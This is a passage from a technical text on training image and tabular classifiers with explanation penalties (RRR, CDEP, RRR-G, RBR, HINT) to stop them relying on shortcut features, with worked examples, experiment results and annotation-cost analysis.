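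$$\lVert A\odot\nabla_x s\rVert^2 \approx \left(\frac{s(x+hd)-s(x)}{h}\right)^2, \qquad d = \frac{A\odot\nabla_x s}{\lVert A\odot\nabla_x s\rVert}$$

The software treats d as a constant, so training needs only ordinary backpropagation. When the masked gradient is exactly zero, the software sets d to zero.

Finlay and Oberman found this roughly 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST-sized networks and roughly 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, training with the penalty took about 33 hours on four graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. So a gradient penalty is practical on large image datasets, although their experiments tested resistance to adversarial examples and not the removal of shortcuts.

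### Setting the penalty weight

People usually choose a setting like λ₁ by training with several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on validation data. This fails if the validation data contain the same shortcut. On Decoy MNIST, a network that relies on the grey squares gets nearly every training image right, so if the squares were equally informative in the validation set, training without the penalty would probably give the best validation accuracy.

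Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about the same size, without consulting validation accuracy. A much smaller penalty would let cross-entropy dominate the loss, and a much larger one would make the labels irrelevant. In most of their runs the rule gave λ₁ = 1,000. When they checked the rule against test accuracy, accuracy was highest in the range where the two terms were similar in size at the start of training, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

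The value 1,000 does not carry over to other projects, because the size of the gradient depends on the units of the input. Rescaling pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies every gradient by 255 and the penalty, which squares the gradients, by about 65,000.

The area of the shortcut matters too. Suppose a grey square covers m pixels, and brightening the whole square by a small amount changes the output by S times that amount. If the network reads the average brightness, each pixel has a gradient of S/m, and the penalty is

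$$m\left(\frac{S}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{S^2}{m}$$

A square twice as wide has four times as many pixels, so the same reliance on it incurs a quarter of the penalty. Large masked regions therefore tend to need a larger λ₁.

The balance between the two terms also shifts during training. In the two-class example, cross-entropy is 0.105 at p = 0.9 and the squared gradient is 2.56, so the terms are equal when λ₁ is about 0.04. At p = 0.99 they are 0.010 and 3.84, and the terms are equal when λ₁ is about 0.003. A tolerance of a factor of ten does not quite cover that change. Logging both terms throughout training is useful, but a small set of examples without the shortcut, if it is possible to collect one, is a better guide than either term.

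Too large a penalty makes the classifier useless. A network that gives every image the same probabilities has zero input gradient everywhere, so it incurs no penalty. Once cross-entropy is negligible by comparison, the loss does little to move the network away from that solution, and Ross and colleagues found that accuracy fell to the level of guessing. In their toy colour task, a model that could use neither of the two rules also did no better than chance, but they had raised λ₁ to a million to get that result. They acknowledge that the accuracy figure may therefore be misleading, and rely instead on the explanations, which had stopped changing in any useful way.

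An oversized penalty can also have subtler effects. In a problem with only two input features and a penalty on both, Ross observed that training began to find areas, usually near the edges of the training data, where it could set the network's gradients to zero. The model's shape then depends on where the penalty is measured.

It also matters when the penalty is switched on. Friedrich and colleagues trained a network on decoy images for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, before switching on RRR. The penalty rose sharply and accuracy dropped sharply before recovering to a high level. They attribute the drop to insufficient tuning. A likely reason is that a network that already relies on the squares has large gradients there, so a λ₁ that suits a fresh network is far too strong for it. Raising λ₁ gradually might help. Rieger and colleagues, who tested fixed values from 0.1 to 10,000 for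 their own penalty, suggest that setting the weight in proportion to the prediction loss might make training more stable.

### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues used the same small architecture throughout, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units. The network has about 41,000 parameters when its input is a 784-pixel MNIST image.

"Right for the Right Reasons" first checked that input gradients reflected what its networks were doing. It compared the gradients with LIME, which explains a single prediction by altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to the results. On Decoy MNIST, both methods highlighted the grey square in an image of a 7 that the network had misclassified as a 3.

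Speed was the larger difference. On a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds to explain one such image, and the gradient took 0.000045 seconds. At those rates, explaining all 60,000 MNIST training images once would take about 26 hours with LIME and 3 seconds with gradients, so only the gradient is fast enough to recompute at every training step.

Each image in Decoy MNIST contains a square of 4 by 4 pixels. In the training images, the square's brightness for digit y is 255 − 25y, so a 0 comes with a white square and a 9 with a dark grey one. In the test images the shades are random, so a network trained without the penalty reached only 55% accuracy, compared with 96% on plain MNIST. When the penalty's mask covered the squares, test accuracy returned to the plain MNIST level.

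The test images still contained the squares, with misleading shades, so the network must have largely stopped responding to them. Later papers repeated the experiment with other networks and found similar recoveries.

**Iris-Cancer** tests the method on tabular data. Ross and colleagues took 50 patients from each of the two classes in a breast cancer dataset and added the measurements of an iris flower to each patient's record, using a different species for each diagnosis. Each of the 100 examples has 30 medical features and 4 flower features, and the flower features predict the diagnosis only because of this pairing.

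An ordinary network averaged 92% accuracy on test data over 350 random splits. When Ross and colleagues removed the flower features from the test data, its accuracy fell to 81%. Networks trained with those features masked had almost the same accuracy whether or not the test data included them. The 11-point drop shows that the ordinary network depended on the flower features, but LIME identified only one important feature, a medical one. The input gradients correctly reflected the dependence, with large values on the flower features.

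Both datasets are easy cases for a mask because the shortcut sits in known pixels or columns that contain nothing else the network needs. The mask covers the shortcut completely, and the core features are enough to classify well without the shortcut. A harder test would be a shortcut that overlaps the evidence or leaves traces elsewhere in the image, as the hospitals did in the pneumonia scans.

In the toy colour dataset, masking the corners of the 5-by-5-pixel images makes the network switch from the corner rule to the top-row rule. To study this switch, Ross and colleagues varied λ₁ and the number of images with masks, then measured what share of the largest gradients fell in each region for 1,000 test images. The switch was gradual, and over a wide range of settings the network used a hybrid of the two rules, with some of its largest gradients in the corners and the rest in the top row.

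Both rules classify the toy test images correctly, so a model that combines them can still score perfectly. If the corners had been a real shortcut, too weak a penalty would have left the model partly dependent on them, and ordinary test accuracy would not have been enough to detect this.

Masks also changed how many labelled images the network needed. Without a penalty, it took almost 10,000 images to reach 95% accuracy. When Ross and colleagues masked everything except the corners, fewer than 100 were enough, because the mask already restricted the network to the relevant pixels. Masking only the corners lowered accuracy until there was enough data. They suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn. With four colours, the corners can match in only 4 ways, while three top-row pixels can all differ in 24. Forbidding a shortcut can therefore leave a harder problem, which may take more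 examples to learn.

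## Obtaining masks and limiting their cost

In the original experiments, the masks took no extra work to obtain because Ross and colleagues had added the shortcuts to the data themselves. The program that drew a grey square on a digit could also record which pixels to mask, and on Iris-Cancer the same four columns could be masked for every patient. Real photographs have no such record, so someone has to mark the irrelevant region in each one.

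An annotator can outline the shortcut, such as the patch beside a lesion, or outline the object and forbid the model from using anything else. Outlining the object forbids background shortcuts that nobody has noticed, which outlining a known shortcut would miss, but it also forbids any legitimate evidence in the background. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used the second method on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. In general, the more they confined a model to the objects, the less accurate it was on ordinary test images, where clues such as a person near a bicycle still helped.

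### What an annotation costs

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) gives prices of 1.2 cents for labelling an image and 3.6 cents for drawing bounding boxes on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A thousand boxes would therefore cost $36. Rao and colleagues used boxes because pixel-by-pixel outlines cost much more. For text, Zaidan's annotators took about twice as long per review when they marked rationales as well as labels.

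An image with a label and a box costs 4.8 cents, four times as much as one with a label alone, so boxes save money only if they reduce the number of images needed by more than fourfold, or if the images themselves are expensive to collect. *Machine Learning from Explanations* argues that boxes pay for themselves because its training method needed at least three times fewer images to reach a given accuracy, and sometimes ten times fewer when the dataset was very small. A threefold reduction would raise the annotation bill by a third.

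That comparison matters less when the data contain a shortcut, because adding labelled images with the same shortcut doesn't help the model distinguish it from the intended rule. Expert time is the serious expense. While anyone can draw a box around a bird, marking the irrelevant parts of a chest X-ray may take a radiologist.

### How many masks a penalty needs

On their toy colour images, Ross and colleagues had to mask about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, before the network switched from the corner rule to the top-row rule. When they included some masked examples in every training batch, 50 in total, or about 0.2% of the data, were enough.

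They don't explain the difference, but it may come from how few masked images each batch contains. The dataset had roughly 20,000 images and each batch had 256. If 50 masked images are scattered at random, about half of the batches contain none, and in those steps the network trains on the prediction loss alone. With 1,000 masked images, a batch contains about 13 on average. An easy remedy is to keep the masked examples in a separate pool and draw a few into every batch. This can also increase the penalty's overall weight, so λ₁ may need adjusting.

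Friedrich and colleagues found that a few dozen masks were enough for RRR on Decoy MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. They also tested a method that uses each mask to make an extra training image, a copy of the original with random values in the marked region, and it needed considerably more masks. This is likely because the originals stay in the training set with their decoy squares intact, so a few dozen corrected copies have little influence on the average loss. Users can raise a penalty's weight to compensate for having few masks, but the extra images in this experiment had no such weight.

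These are easy cases because the shortcut looks much the same in every image and is always in a corner. A network that has stopped responding to the corners of 50 toy images has probably stopped responding to corners in general. If a shortcut varied more in shape, colour and position, a few dozen examples might not be enough.

The number of masks needed also depends on the rest of the training procedure. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) found that removing masks from Decoy MNIST hardly changed RRR's worst-group accuracy when they left weight decay alone, but that accuracy fell quickly when they reduced weight decay in the same proportion as the masks. They propose a stricter penalty, R4, which limits the largest masked gradient in a small neighbourhood of each training example. The strongest version of R4 kept its accuracy until no masks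 were left.

Rao and colleagues tested small numbers of boxes on more realistic images. Their penalty, the *Energy loss*, uses attributions instead of raw gradients. Let a_d be the positive part of the attribution at pixel d, and let b_d be 1 inside the object's box and 0 outside. Training maximizes the share of attribution that falls inside the box:

$$\text{share inside} = \frac{\sum_d b_d\, a_d}{\sum_d a_d}$$

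With boxes on 1% of the VOC training images (25 images), the share of the explanation inside the box rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images gave nearly the same result as boxes on all of them. However, the loss directly optimizes this share, so an increase shows that the explanations moved, which is weaker evidence than a change in predictions.

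Rao and colleagues did measure predictions in their experiment on Waterbirds-100. In this version of Waterbirds, all training images of waterbirds have water backgrounds and all those of landbirds have land backgrounds, so a model can classify every training image by the background alone. The experiment again used boxes on 1% of the training images, and the results were averaged over four runs.

| Training | Accuracy on waterbirds over land | Overall accuracy |
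|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| Energy loss, boxes on 1% of images | 56.1% | 71.2% |

A gain of almost 13 points from so few boxes is impressive, but with only two classes, 56% is little better than guessing. The network must still have depended heavily on the background.

### How accurate the masks have to be

Friedrich and colleagues tested incomplete masks by marking only half of each relevant region. They used Decoy MNIST and a version of it with pictures of clothing instead of digits. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training, which reached 78.9% on the digits and 58.3% on the clothing. RRR-G applies the RRR penalty to activation maps from a late layer of the network, and HINT rewards attribution to regions people have marked as relevant.

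| Method | Digits, half masks | Digits, full masks | Clothing, half masks | Clothing, full masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.6 | +19.9 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| RRR-G | +9.5 | +18.5 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| CDEP | +17.9 | +18.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
| Extra training images | +6.7 | +20.0 | +3.4 | +29.4 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +21.0 | −0.1 |

Half masks worked nearly as well as full ones for RRR on the digits, but with them RRR lost 7 points on the clothing and RRR-G lost 8 or 9 points on both datasets. Friedrich and colleagues describe half masks as nearly on a par with full ones, which does not fit those losses. CDEP did well with half masks, but it did almost as well on the digits with masks over arbitrary regions, so its results are weak evidence about mask quality. Adding corrected copies of the training images worked worst, because each copy still contained half of the square.

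RRR's success with half masks is surprising, because the whole square has one shade and the unmasked half therefore contains the same information as the masked half. In the linear model with two identical features, even a weak penalty on one moved all the weight to the other, and the same could have happened here. The network's design probably prevented it. Friedrich and colleagues used a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, and its 5-by-5-pixel filters were larger than the 4-by-4-pixel squares. Such a network can't easily respond to one half of a square and ignore the other. A network with a separate weight for each pixel could do so more easily, so a half mask might achieve much less there.

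The HINT result on the clothing is odd because marking half of the relevant region raised accuracy by 21 points, while marking all of it didn't raise accuracy at all. The spread over five runs was under 5 points in both cases, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that rewarding the right region was not enough to overcome the squares, but this doesn't explain why rewarding half of it worked.

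Ghitu and colleagues shrank, enlarged, slightly shifted or completely misplaced the masks for Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM, a set of skin-lesion images with a coloured patch added in one corner. Enlarged masks did the most harm because they also covered core features, which training then suppressed. Shrunken masks did very little harm. Shifted and misplaced masks also lowered accuracy, particularly on Decoy DERM, where the masks are larger. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the quality of masks matters more than their number, but they ran this test only on R4, and RRR may respond differently.

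Rao and colleagues enlarged their boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%, and the Energy loss worked almost as well as before. Their boxes surround the object, so enlarging them shrinks the forbidden area, as a smaller mask would in Ghitu's experiment. Both results suggest leaving a margin around anything that might be evidence. This agrees with Carton's experiments on text, where adding irrelevant words to a rationale did less damage than removing relevant ones.

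A generous margin is safe only with some losses. Rao and colleagues also tested an older loss that pushes attribution to be equally high everywhere inside the box. With that loss, results got steadily worse as the boxes grew, because the model had to attribute its prediction to the extra background too. RRR avoids this problem because it sets no target for the unmasked region. But the model can still use anything inside the margin, such as a strip of water around a bird.

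### Masks from rules and from other models

When a shortcut has a recognizable appearance, a short program can find it. Rieger and colleagues did this for ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs in which about half of the 19,372 benign images, and none of the malignant ones, include a coloured patch. They used a standard algorithm called SLIC to split each photograph into segments of similar colour, and a patch usually formed its own segment. They then marked the segments whose average colour differed substantially from typical white skin. This produced masks for thousands of images without manual outlining.

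The rule would miss a patch close to the colour of skin, and on darker skin it might mark the skin itself. It also finds only the shortcut that someone wrote it to find. After Friedrich and colleagues penalized the patches in ISIC, the network's attribution maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs. The researchers had not known about these corners, and no patch detector would have masked them.

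Salient ImageNet is a dataset of masks that relies on human judgement but applies each judgement to many images. People inspected single neurons near the output of a trained network. For each neuron, they looked at the few images that activated it most, with heat maps showing where it responded, and decided whether the highlighted thing was part of the object or merely tended to appear with it. The neuron's activation map then served as a mask on other images of the same class. The judgements covered 52,521 images in 232 classes. The method assumes that a neuron responds to the same thing in all those images, and it can't mask a shortcut that none of the inspected neurons responds to.

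Ghitu and colleagues used about 5,000 of these images to fine-tune a pretrained network. They measured its *relative core sensitivity*, which is higher when changes to core regions affect the output more than changes to masked regions do. RRR raised this score only from 48.5 to 51.6, and accuracy fell from 99.1% to 95.5%. A version of R4 reached 68.5 with the same masks and no loss of accuracy. The masks therefore contained useful information that RRR did not use, and better masks might not have helped it much.

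It is even cheaper to describe the relevant object in words. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions, which can score how well a phrase matches a picture. Their method works as follows:

1. Someone writes one or two phrases for the whole dataset, such as "a photo of a bird".
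2. For each training image, CLIP computes how well the phrase matches, and an attribution method called Grad-CAM shows which parts of the image produced the match.
3. The result is a coarse map of 7 by 7 cells, which the program enlarges to the size of the image and rescales to values between 0 and 1.
4. The classifier trains with an RRR-style penalty that is strongest where the map is weakest.

If m_d is the map's value at pixel d and y is the classifier's output, the penalty for one image is

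$$\lambda\sum_d (1-m_d)\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_d}\right|$$

The factor 1 − m_d is a soft mask. It nearly removes the penalty on pixels that CLIP links strongly to the phrase, and applies part of the penalty to pixels whose link is uncertain. This suits a coarse map, in which each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and the bird's outline is blurred.

On Waterbirds-100, worst-group accuracy was about 15 points higher than with the best alternative that Petryk and colleagues tested, a network that learns its own attention map without guidance. On the usual version of Waterbirds, where about 5% of the training images contradict the shortcut, the lead over the best alternative was 2.9 points. CLIP was often worse than an ordinarily trained network at telling waterbirds from landbirds, but it could find the bird, which was all that the mask required.

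Petryk and colleagues also used the same Waterbirds-100 training images and labels with phrases such as "a photo of a landscape", and tested whether the network could classify the *background* instead of the bird. Worst-group accuracy on this task rose from 72.9% to about 80%, so the choice of phrase helped determine which rule the network learned.

The results were more mixed on photographs of people. The task was to predict whether a caption would refer to a man or a woman, and the phrase was "a photo of a person". The network's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 74.2% on women but fell from 83.6% to 79.8% on men. Its errors became more balanced between the two groups, partly because it now mistook more men for women.

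This method fails when CLIP's map highlights the wrong region. Petryk and colleagues show examples where the map missed the bird or the meat, and the classifier learned to use the distracting region. CLIP may also have trouble with complicated phrases, such as one that identifies a person by their shirt colour and the table they are sitting next to. The method doesn't depend on CLIP in particular, so a model that locates phrases more reliably could replace it. But a better model would not help when the shortcut and the evidence occupy the same pixels. Petryk and colleagues give the example of predicting a person's age when race is the shortcut, since both are visible in the same face.

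### Find-another-explanation: changing the rule without masks

Ross and colleagues call their procedure of repeatedly masking the largest gradients and retraining *find-another-explanation*. It needs no annotations, only an expert to choose among the models at the end. Let θ_i be the parameters learned with mask A_i. The masks grow from round to round:

$$A_0 = 0, \qquad A_{i+1} = A_i \cup M_c\big[\nabla_x f(x;\theta_i)\big]$$

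Here M_c marks every gradient component that is at least c times the largest, and each new mask keeps the earlier marks. Ross and colleagues often set c to 0.67, which typically marked 2–5% of the components. For a 784-pixel digit, this is 16 to 39 pixels, and the grey square covers 16.

The procedure worked well on the two datasets with planted shortcuts. On Decoy MNIST, one round of retraining restored the accuracy that the network had reached on plain MNIST. On Iris-Cancer, the first model relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later models, trained without annotations marking those measurements as misleading, did worse on the training data but better on test data that lacked them.

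Later rounds were less reliable. On the toy colour images, which have only two working rules, the third round failed and left a model with noisy gradients. On 20 Newsgroups, where the network sorted online posts into atheist and Christian discussions, the most important words changed from round to round and mostly remained plausible, but test accuracy was unstable. On Decoy MNIST, the last model used the grey squares again in some images.

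That last failure probably happens because the mask accumulates. The penalty discourages the model from using masked features but doesn't forbid it. By the final round, the mask covers many of the digit's own pixels as well as the squares, so the squares are no longer at a particular disadvantage, and they are still the best predictor of the training labels. The expert therefore shouldn't assume that a later model is safer than an earlier one.

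The procedure also relies on the network learning the shortcut first. If the first model used mainly core features, the second round would penalize those and push the network *towards* the shortcut. The expert cannot tell which has happened from training accuracy, and in practice there may be no decorrelated test set, so they have to judge from the gradients. This is easy when the gradients highlight a grey square. It would be much harder if the shortcut were something like the hospital in the pneumonia scans, which a network could identify from most regions of the image.

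The models can reduce the cost of annotation even if none of them is good enough to use. Ross and colleagues suggest prioritizing the examples on which the models disagree. The choice of rule changes the answer on these examples, so annotating them is likely to be a better use of a person's time than annotating a random sample.

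## Penalizing other kinds of explanation

Input-gradient penalties have several faults. The gradient can be zero for a feature that contributed a lot to the prediction, and it treats pixels one at a time. Penalizing it requires a second differentiation and doesn't teach the model which features it should use. Later methods keep the general form of the RRR loss, a prediction error plus λ times an explanation error, but replace the input gradient with another explanation. Each replacement fixes some of these faults but usually introduces a new one.

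### CDEP: splitting the forward pass

CDEP penalizes a *contribution*, the part of the network's output that comes from a chosen group of features. It measures this contribution with contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu designed in 2018 for networks that process text, and Singh, Murdoch and Yu extended to image networks.

The input goes through the network once, but every unit carries two numbers instead of one. The first, β, is the part due to the chosen group, and the second, γ, is everything else. They always add up to the unit's ordinary value. A linear layer multiplies both parts by its weights and divides its bias between them in proportion to their sizes. A ReLU unit gives the group whatever the group would have produced alone, and the rest gets the remainder:

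$$\beta' = \text{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \text{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma) - \text{ReLU}(\beta)$$

One example is a single unit that computes ReLU(2x_s − 3x_c), where x_s is the shortcut feature and x_c is a core feature. The chosen group is the shortcut feature, and x_s = 2.

| | x_c = 1 | x_c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut's part after the linear layer (β) | 4 | 4 |
| The rest after the linear layer (γ) | −3 | −6 |
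| Output of the ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| Shortcut's part after the ReLU (β′) | 4 | 4 |
| The rest after the ReLU (γ′) | −3 | −4 |
| Input gradient for the shortcut | 2 | 0 |

In the right-hand column the unit is off, so the input gradient is zero and RRR imposes no penalty. Contextual decomposition still assigns 4 to the shortcut, because the shortcut would have switched the unit on if the core feature had not cancelled it.

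The ReLU rule also misses a shortcut's effect when the shortcut's contribution to a unit is negative. Suppose the shortcut contributes −4 and the rest contributes 6. The shortcut lowers the unit's output from 6 to 2, but the rule assigns it ReLU(−4), which is 0. The penalty may therefore be too small for a network that uses a shortcut to suppress units.

Rieger and colleagues add the contributions to the usual cross-entropy:

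$$-\sum_i \log \hat{y}_{i,c_i} + \lambda\sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S}\big\rVert_1$$

Here β(x_{i,S}) lists what feature group S contributes to each class's logit on example i, and t is the target for that contribution. The target is zero for a coloured patch. Other targets are possible, which is how the COMPAS experiment could give race more importance. (Their description also applies a softmax to the scores. This fits awkwardly with a target of zero, since a group that contributes nothing would then score 1/K for each of K classes.)

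The penalty uses absolute values where RRR uses squares, so it can remove a feature completely. In the one-feature linear model, a squared penalty shrinks the weight to ρ/(1+λ), which never reaches zero. For positive ρ, an absolute penalty on the contribution w₁x₁ reduces the weight to ρ − λm/2, where m is the average absolute value of x₁. The weight is exactly zero once λ reaches 2ρ/m.

### Penalizing single pixels but not groups

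Contributions do not add up across features, so CDEP can penalize single pixels without penalizing combinations of pixels. Rieger and colleagues used this on digits where each class has its own colour. One pixel reveals the colour, but recognizing a shape takes several. They penalized the contributions of randomly sampled single pixels, which partly shifted the network from relying on colour to relying on shape.

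A small network that detects whether two pixels are both bright shows why this can work. It computes the smaller of the two values:

$$\min(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[x_1+x_2-\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)\big]$$

Let x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.9, so the output is 0.9. The decomposition gives the first pixel alone ½(1 − 1 − 0) = 0 and the second pixel alone 0, but gives the two together the full 0.9. A penalty on single-pixel contributions is therefore zero for this network, whereas a network that adds up brightness would be penalized for every pixel. RRR can't make this distinction. With both pixels masked, it would penalize the detector too, because the gradient for the dimmer pixel is 1.

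### What CDEP costs

The forward pass computes the contributions, so one ordinary backward pass can differentiate the whole loss. RRR needs a second differentiation only because its explanation is itself a derivative.

CDEP does not generally save time or memory, because the network has to carry two sets of values through every layer. On Decoy MNIST, Rieger and colleagues found that CDEP took about 50% longer than RRR and used about 50% more memory. CDEP does save computation when the early layers of a pretrained network are frozen, because the decomposition up to the last frozen layer never changes, so the program can compute it once and store it.

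CDEP also needs a decomposition rule for every type of layer, so a network with an unusual layer requires a new rule. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) warn in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* that CDEP may be difficult or impossible to apply to attention-based networks.

### Grad-CAM and the diseased sugar beet

Pixel gradients are often noisy, and a single pixel rarely means anything by itself. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) introduced RRR-G, which builds on the explanation method Grad-CAM. It applies the penalty to the last convolutional layer of an image network, where units respond to larger patterns but still correspond to positions in the image.

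The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, one for each pattern it has learned. Let h_kij be the value of grid k at position (i, j), let P be the number of positions, and let z_c be the logit of class c. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight for that pattern, then adds up the weighted grids:

$$a_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_{kij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k\, h_{kij}\Big)$$

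The map M has large values where the image contains patterns that raise the score of class c. For display, software enlarges the map to the size of the image.

The name RRR-G covers two different losses. Schramowski and colleagues replace the pixel gradient in the RRR penalty with the gradient with respect to h. Friedrich and colleagues penalize the normalized map M. The two penalties can differ at a grid cell where no pattern is active, since M is zero there however large the gradient is.

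Either way, the extra differentiation covers only the last few layers, so RRR-G takes less compute than RRR. But each cell in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image, so a cell just outside the mask can carry information from pixels inside it without being penalized.

Schramowski and colleagues tried the method on a real scientific dataset. They cut discs from the leaves of healthy sugar beet plants and of plants they had infected with the leaf-spot fungus *Cercospora beticola*, then laid the discs on agar, a nutrient gel. They photographed the discs with a hyperspectral camera, which records many wavelengths, including some invisible to people. This produced 2,410 images, 1,906 of which show infected leaves. Because they photographed each disc on up to five days, they put all images of a disc in either the training data or the test data.

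A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50%). This was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network relied on the leaf when it classified a sample as healthy and on the agar when it classified one as infected, even if the leaf had obvious spots. The agar did reflect light differently under infected leaves.

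The correction used a mask that covered everything except the leaf. There was no test set without the agar clue, so Schramowski and colleagues made two substitutes by painting over the background of the test images.

| Hyperspectral test images | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

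The last row is the most convincing because, without the usual background, the ordinary network did no better than chance, while the corrected one still classified most samples correctly. But the corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. It may still have used the agar a little, or the painted images may have been strange enough to lower any network's accuracy. This test can't distinguish between those explanations.

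The correction failed on ordinary colour images of the same leaves. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no penalty weight between 0.1 and 1,000 made the network ignore the agar background entirely. Schramowski and colleagues point out that the hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range to judge the leaf. Colour images lack those wavelengths, so the network had less information to use in place of the agar when the penalty discouraged it from using the background.

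### Explanatory interactive learning

In the plant study, a biologist looked at the explanations, judged that the background was never a valid reason, and had the network retrained. Schramowski and colleagues present this as one case of *explanatory interactive learning*, or XIL, which repeats the following loop:

1. The program selects an example and shows the user the model's prediction and an explanation of it.
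2. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label.
3. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant parts.
4. The program turns those marks into a mask for an explanation penalty, or into extra training examples with the marked parts randomized.
5. The model trains again, and the loop continues until the user is satisfied or the budget runs out.

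The loop suits scientific problems, where an expert may recognize a bad reason without knowing the good one. In the plant study, the masks for every image came from a single judgement, so it does not show how many rounds a harder problem would take.

One weakness of the loop is that the user decides when to stop by looking at explanations. Schramowski and colleagues also chose the penalty weight for the hyperspectral network, λ₁ = 20, by inspecting the maps. They had few alternatives without clean validation data, but judging by explanations favours models whose explanations look right, which the penalty already trains for.

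Their user study suggests that explanations affect how much people trust a model. They showed 106 participants a simulated AI learning to classify tiny black-and-white images, with its accuracy rising to 100%. Some participants saw no explanations, some saw explanations that settled on the correct rule, and others saw explanations that settled on a wrong one. The wrong-rule group trusted the AI significantly less than either of the other groups did, although its predictions were identical in all three. Participants who saw correct explanations did not trust it significantly more than those who saw none. If a penalty made a model's explanations look right without changing its behaviour, people would probably trust the model more than they should.

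### Right for better reasons: influence functions

*Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) introduces a penalty called RBR that uses an *influence function*. This function estimates how the learned parameters would have changed if a training example had been slightly different, so it describes training, whereas an input gradient describes the finished model. Shao and colleagues argue that input gradients are blurry and noisy, and that adding influence makes the explanation sharper near the boundary between classes.

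For a training example with loss ℓ, the influence of its features x on the parameters θ is, up to sign,

$$H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell$$

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average loss with respect to every pair of parameters. For the original RRR network, with its 41,000 parameters, H would have about 1.7 billion entries. Shao and colleagues avoid it by replacing H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which leaves only the mixed derivatives. They add these up over the parameters and multiply the result by the RRR gradient:

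$$\lambda\sum_n\sum_d\big(A_{nd}\,I_{nd}\,g_{nd}\big)^2, \qquad I_{nd} = \sum_j\frac{\partial^2\ell_n}{\partial x_{nd}\,\partial\theta_j}, \qquad g_{nd} = \frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

Multiplying the two factors makes the penalty fade as the network becomes confident, a problem that RRR had avoided. With two classes, this happens because every mixed derivative of the cross-entropy contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. The same factor makes the explanation look sharp near the class boundary, where confidence is low. It may also be one reason why Friedrich and colleagues had to set λ to 100,000 for RBR on Decoy MNIST, compared with 10 for RRR.

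Shao and colleagues allow a mask value of −1 for features the model should use, but the published loss squares the mask, so −1 and 1 result in the same penalty.

The theory behind influence functions is shaky for neural networks. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, note that the method assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, report that existing estimates poorly predict what happens when an example is removed and the network retrained, and that an example's influence fades as training continues. RBR also drops H, so it is safer to treat it as another gradient penalty than as a constraint on what the model learned from each example.

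RBR requires a lot of computation because training has to differentiate the mixed derivatives once more. On Decoy MNIST, Shao and colleagues report that it took 9 minutes, compared with 7 for RRR, and needed fewer passes through the data before the network recovered, but their network had only 15 hidden units. With a convolutional network, Friedrich and colleagues measured 1,009 seconds for RBR and 492 for RRR. They also had to cap the penalty to stop gradients from exploding, and some runs still ended up doing no better than guessing.

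### HINT: rewarding the right region

A model penalized for using certain wrong regions can still use other wrong ones. Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT) instead rewards sensitivity to the right region. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Taking a HINT* for models that answer questions about images. Such a model may ignore the picture and answer "yellow" whenever the question mentions the colour of bananas.

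The human input came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a question and a blurred image, and sharpened parts of it until they could answer. These records cover 40,554 pairs of images and questions, about 6% of the dataset. HINT compares them with the model region by region:

1. Each region gets a human score between 0 and 1, which is higher when people's attention was denser inside the region than outside it.
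2. Each region also gets a network score α, the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the features that describe the region.
3. For every pair of regions that the two scores rank in opposite orders, the loss adds the difference between the network scores.

$$L = \sum_{(r',r)\ \text{misranked}} \lvert\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r\rvert + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

Suppose people relied on the bananas more than on the market stall behind them, but the network's scores are 0.5 for the bananas and 2.0 for the stall. The pair adds 1.5 to the loss. Training can remove this penalty by raising the bananas' score, lowering the stall's, or both.

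HINT ranks the regions, so it does not need a target size for any gradient, but it does not guarantee that the model becomes less sensitive to lower-ranked regions. If the bananas' score rises to 2.1 and the stall's stays at 2.0, the loss for that pair is zero, though the model is as sensitive to the stall as before.

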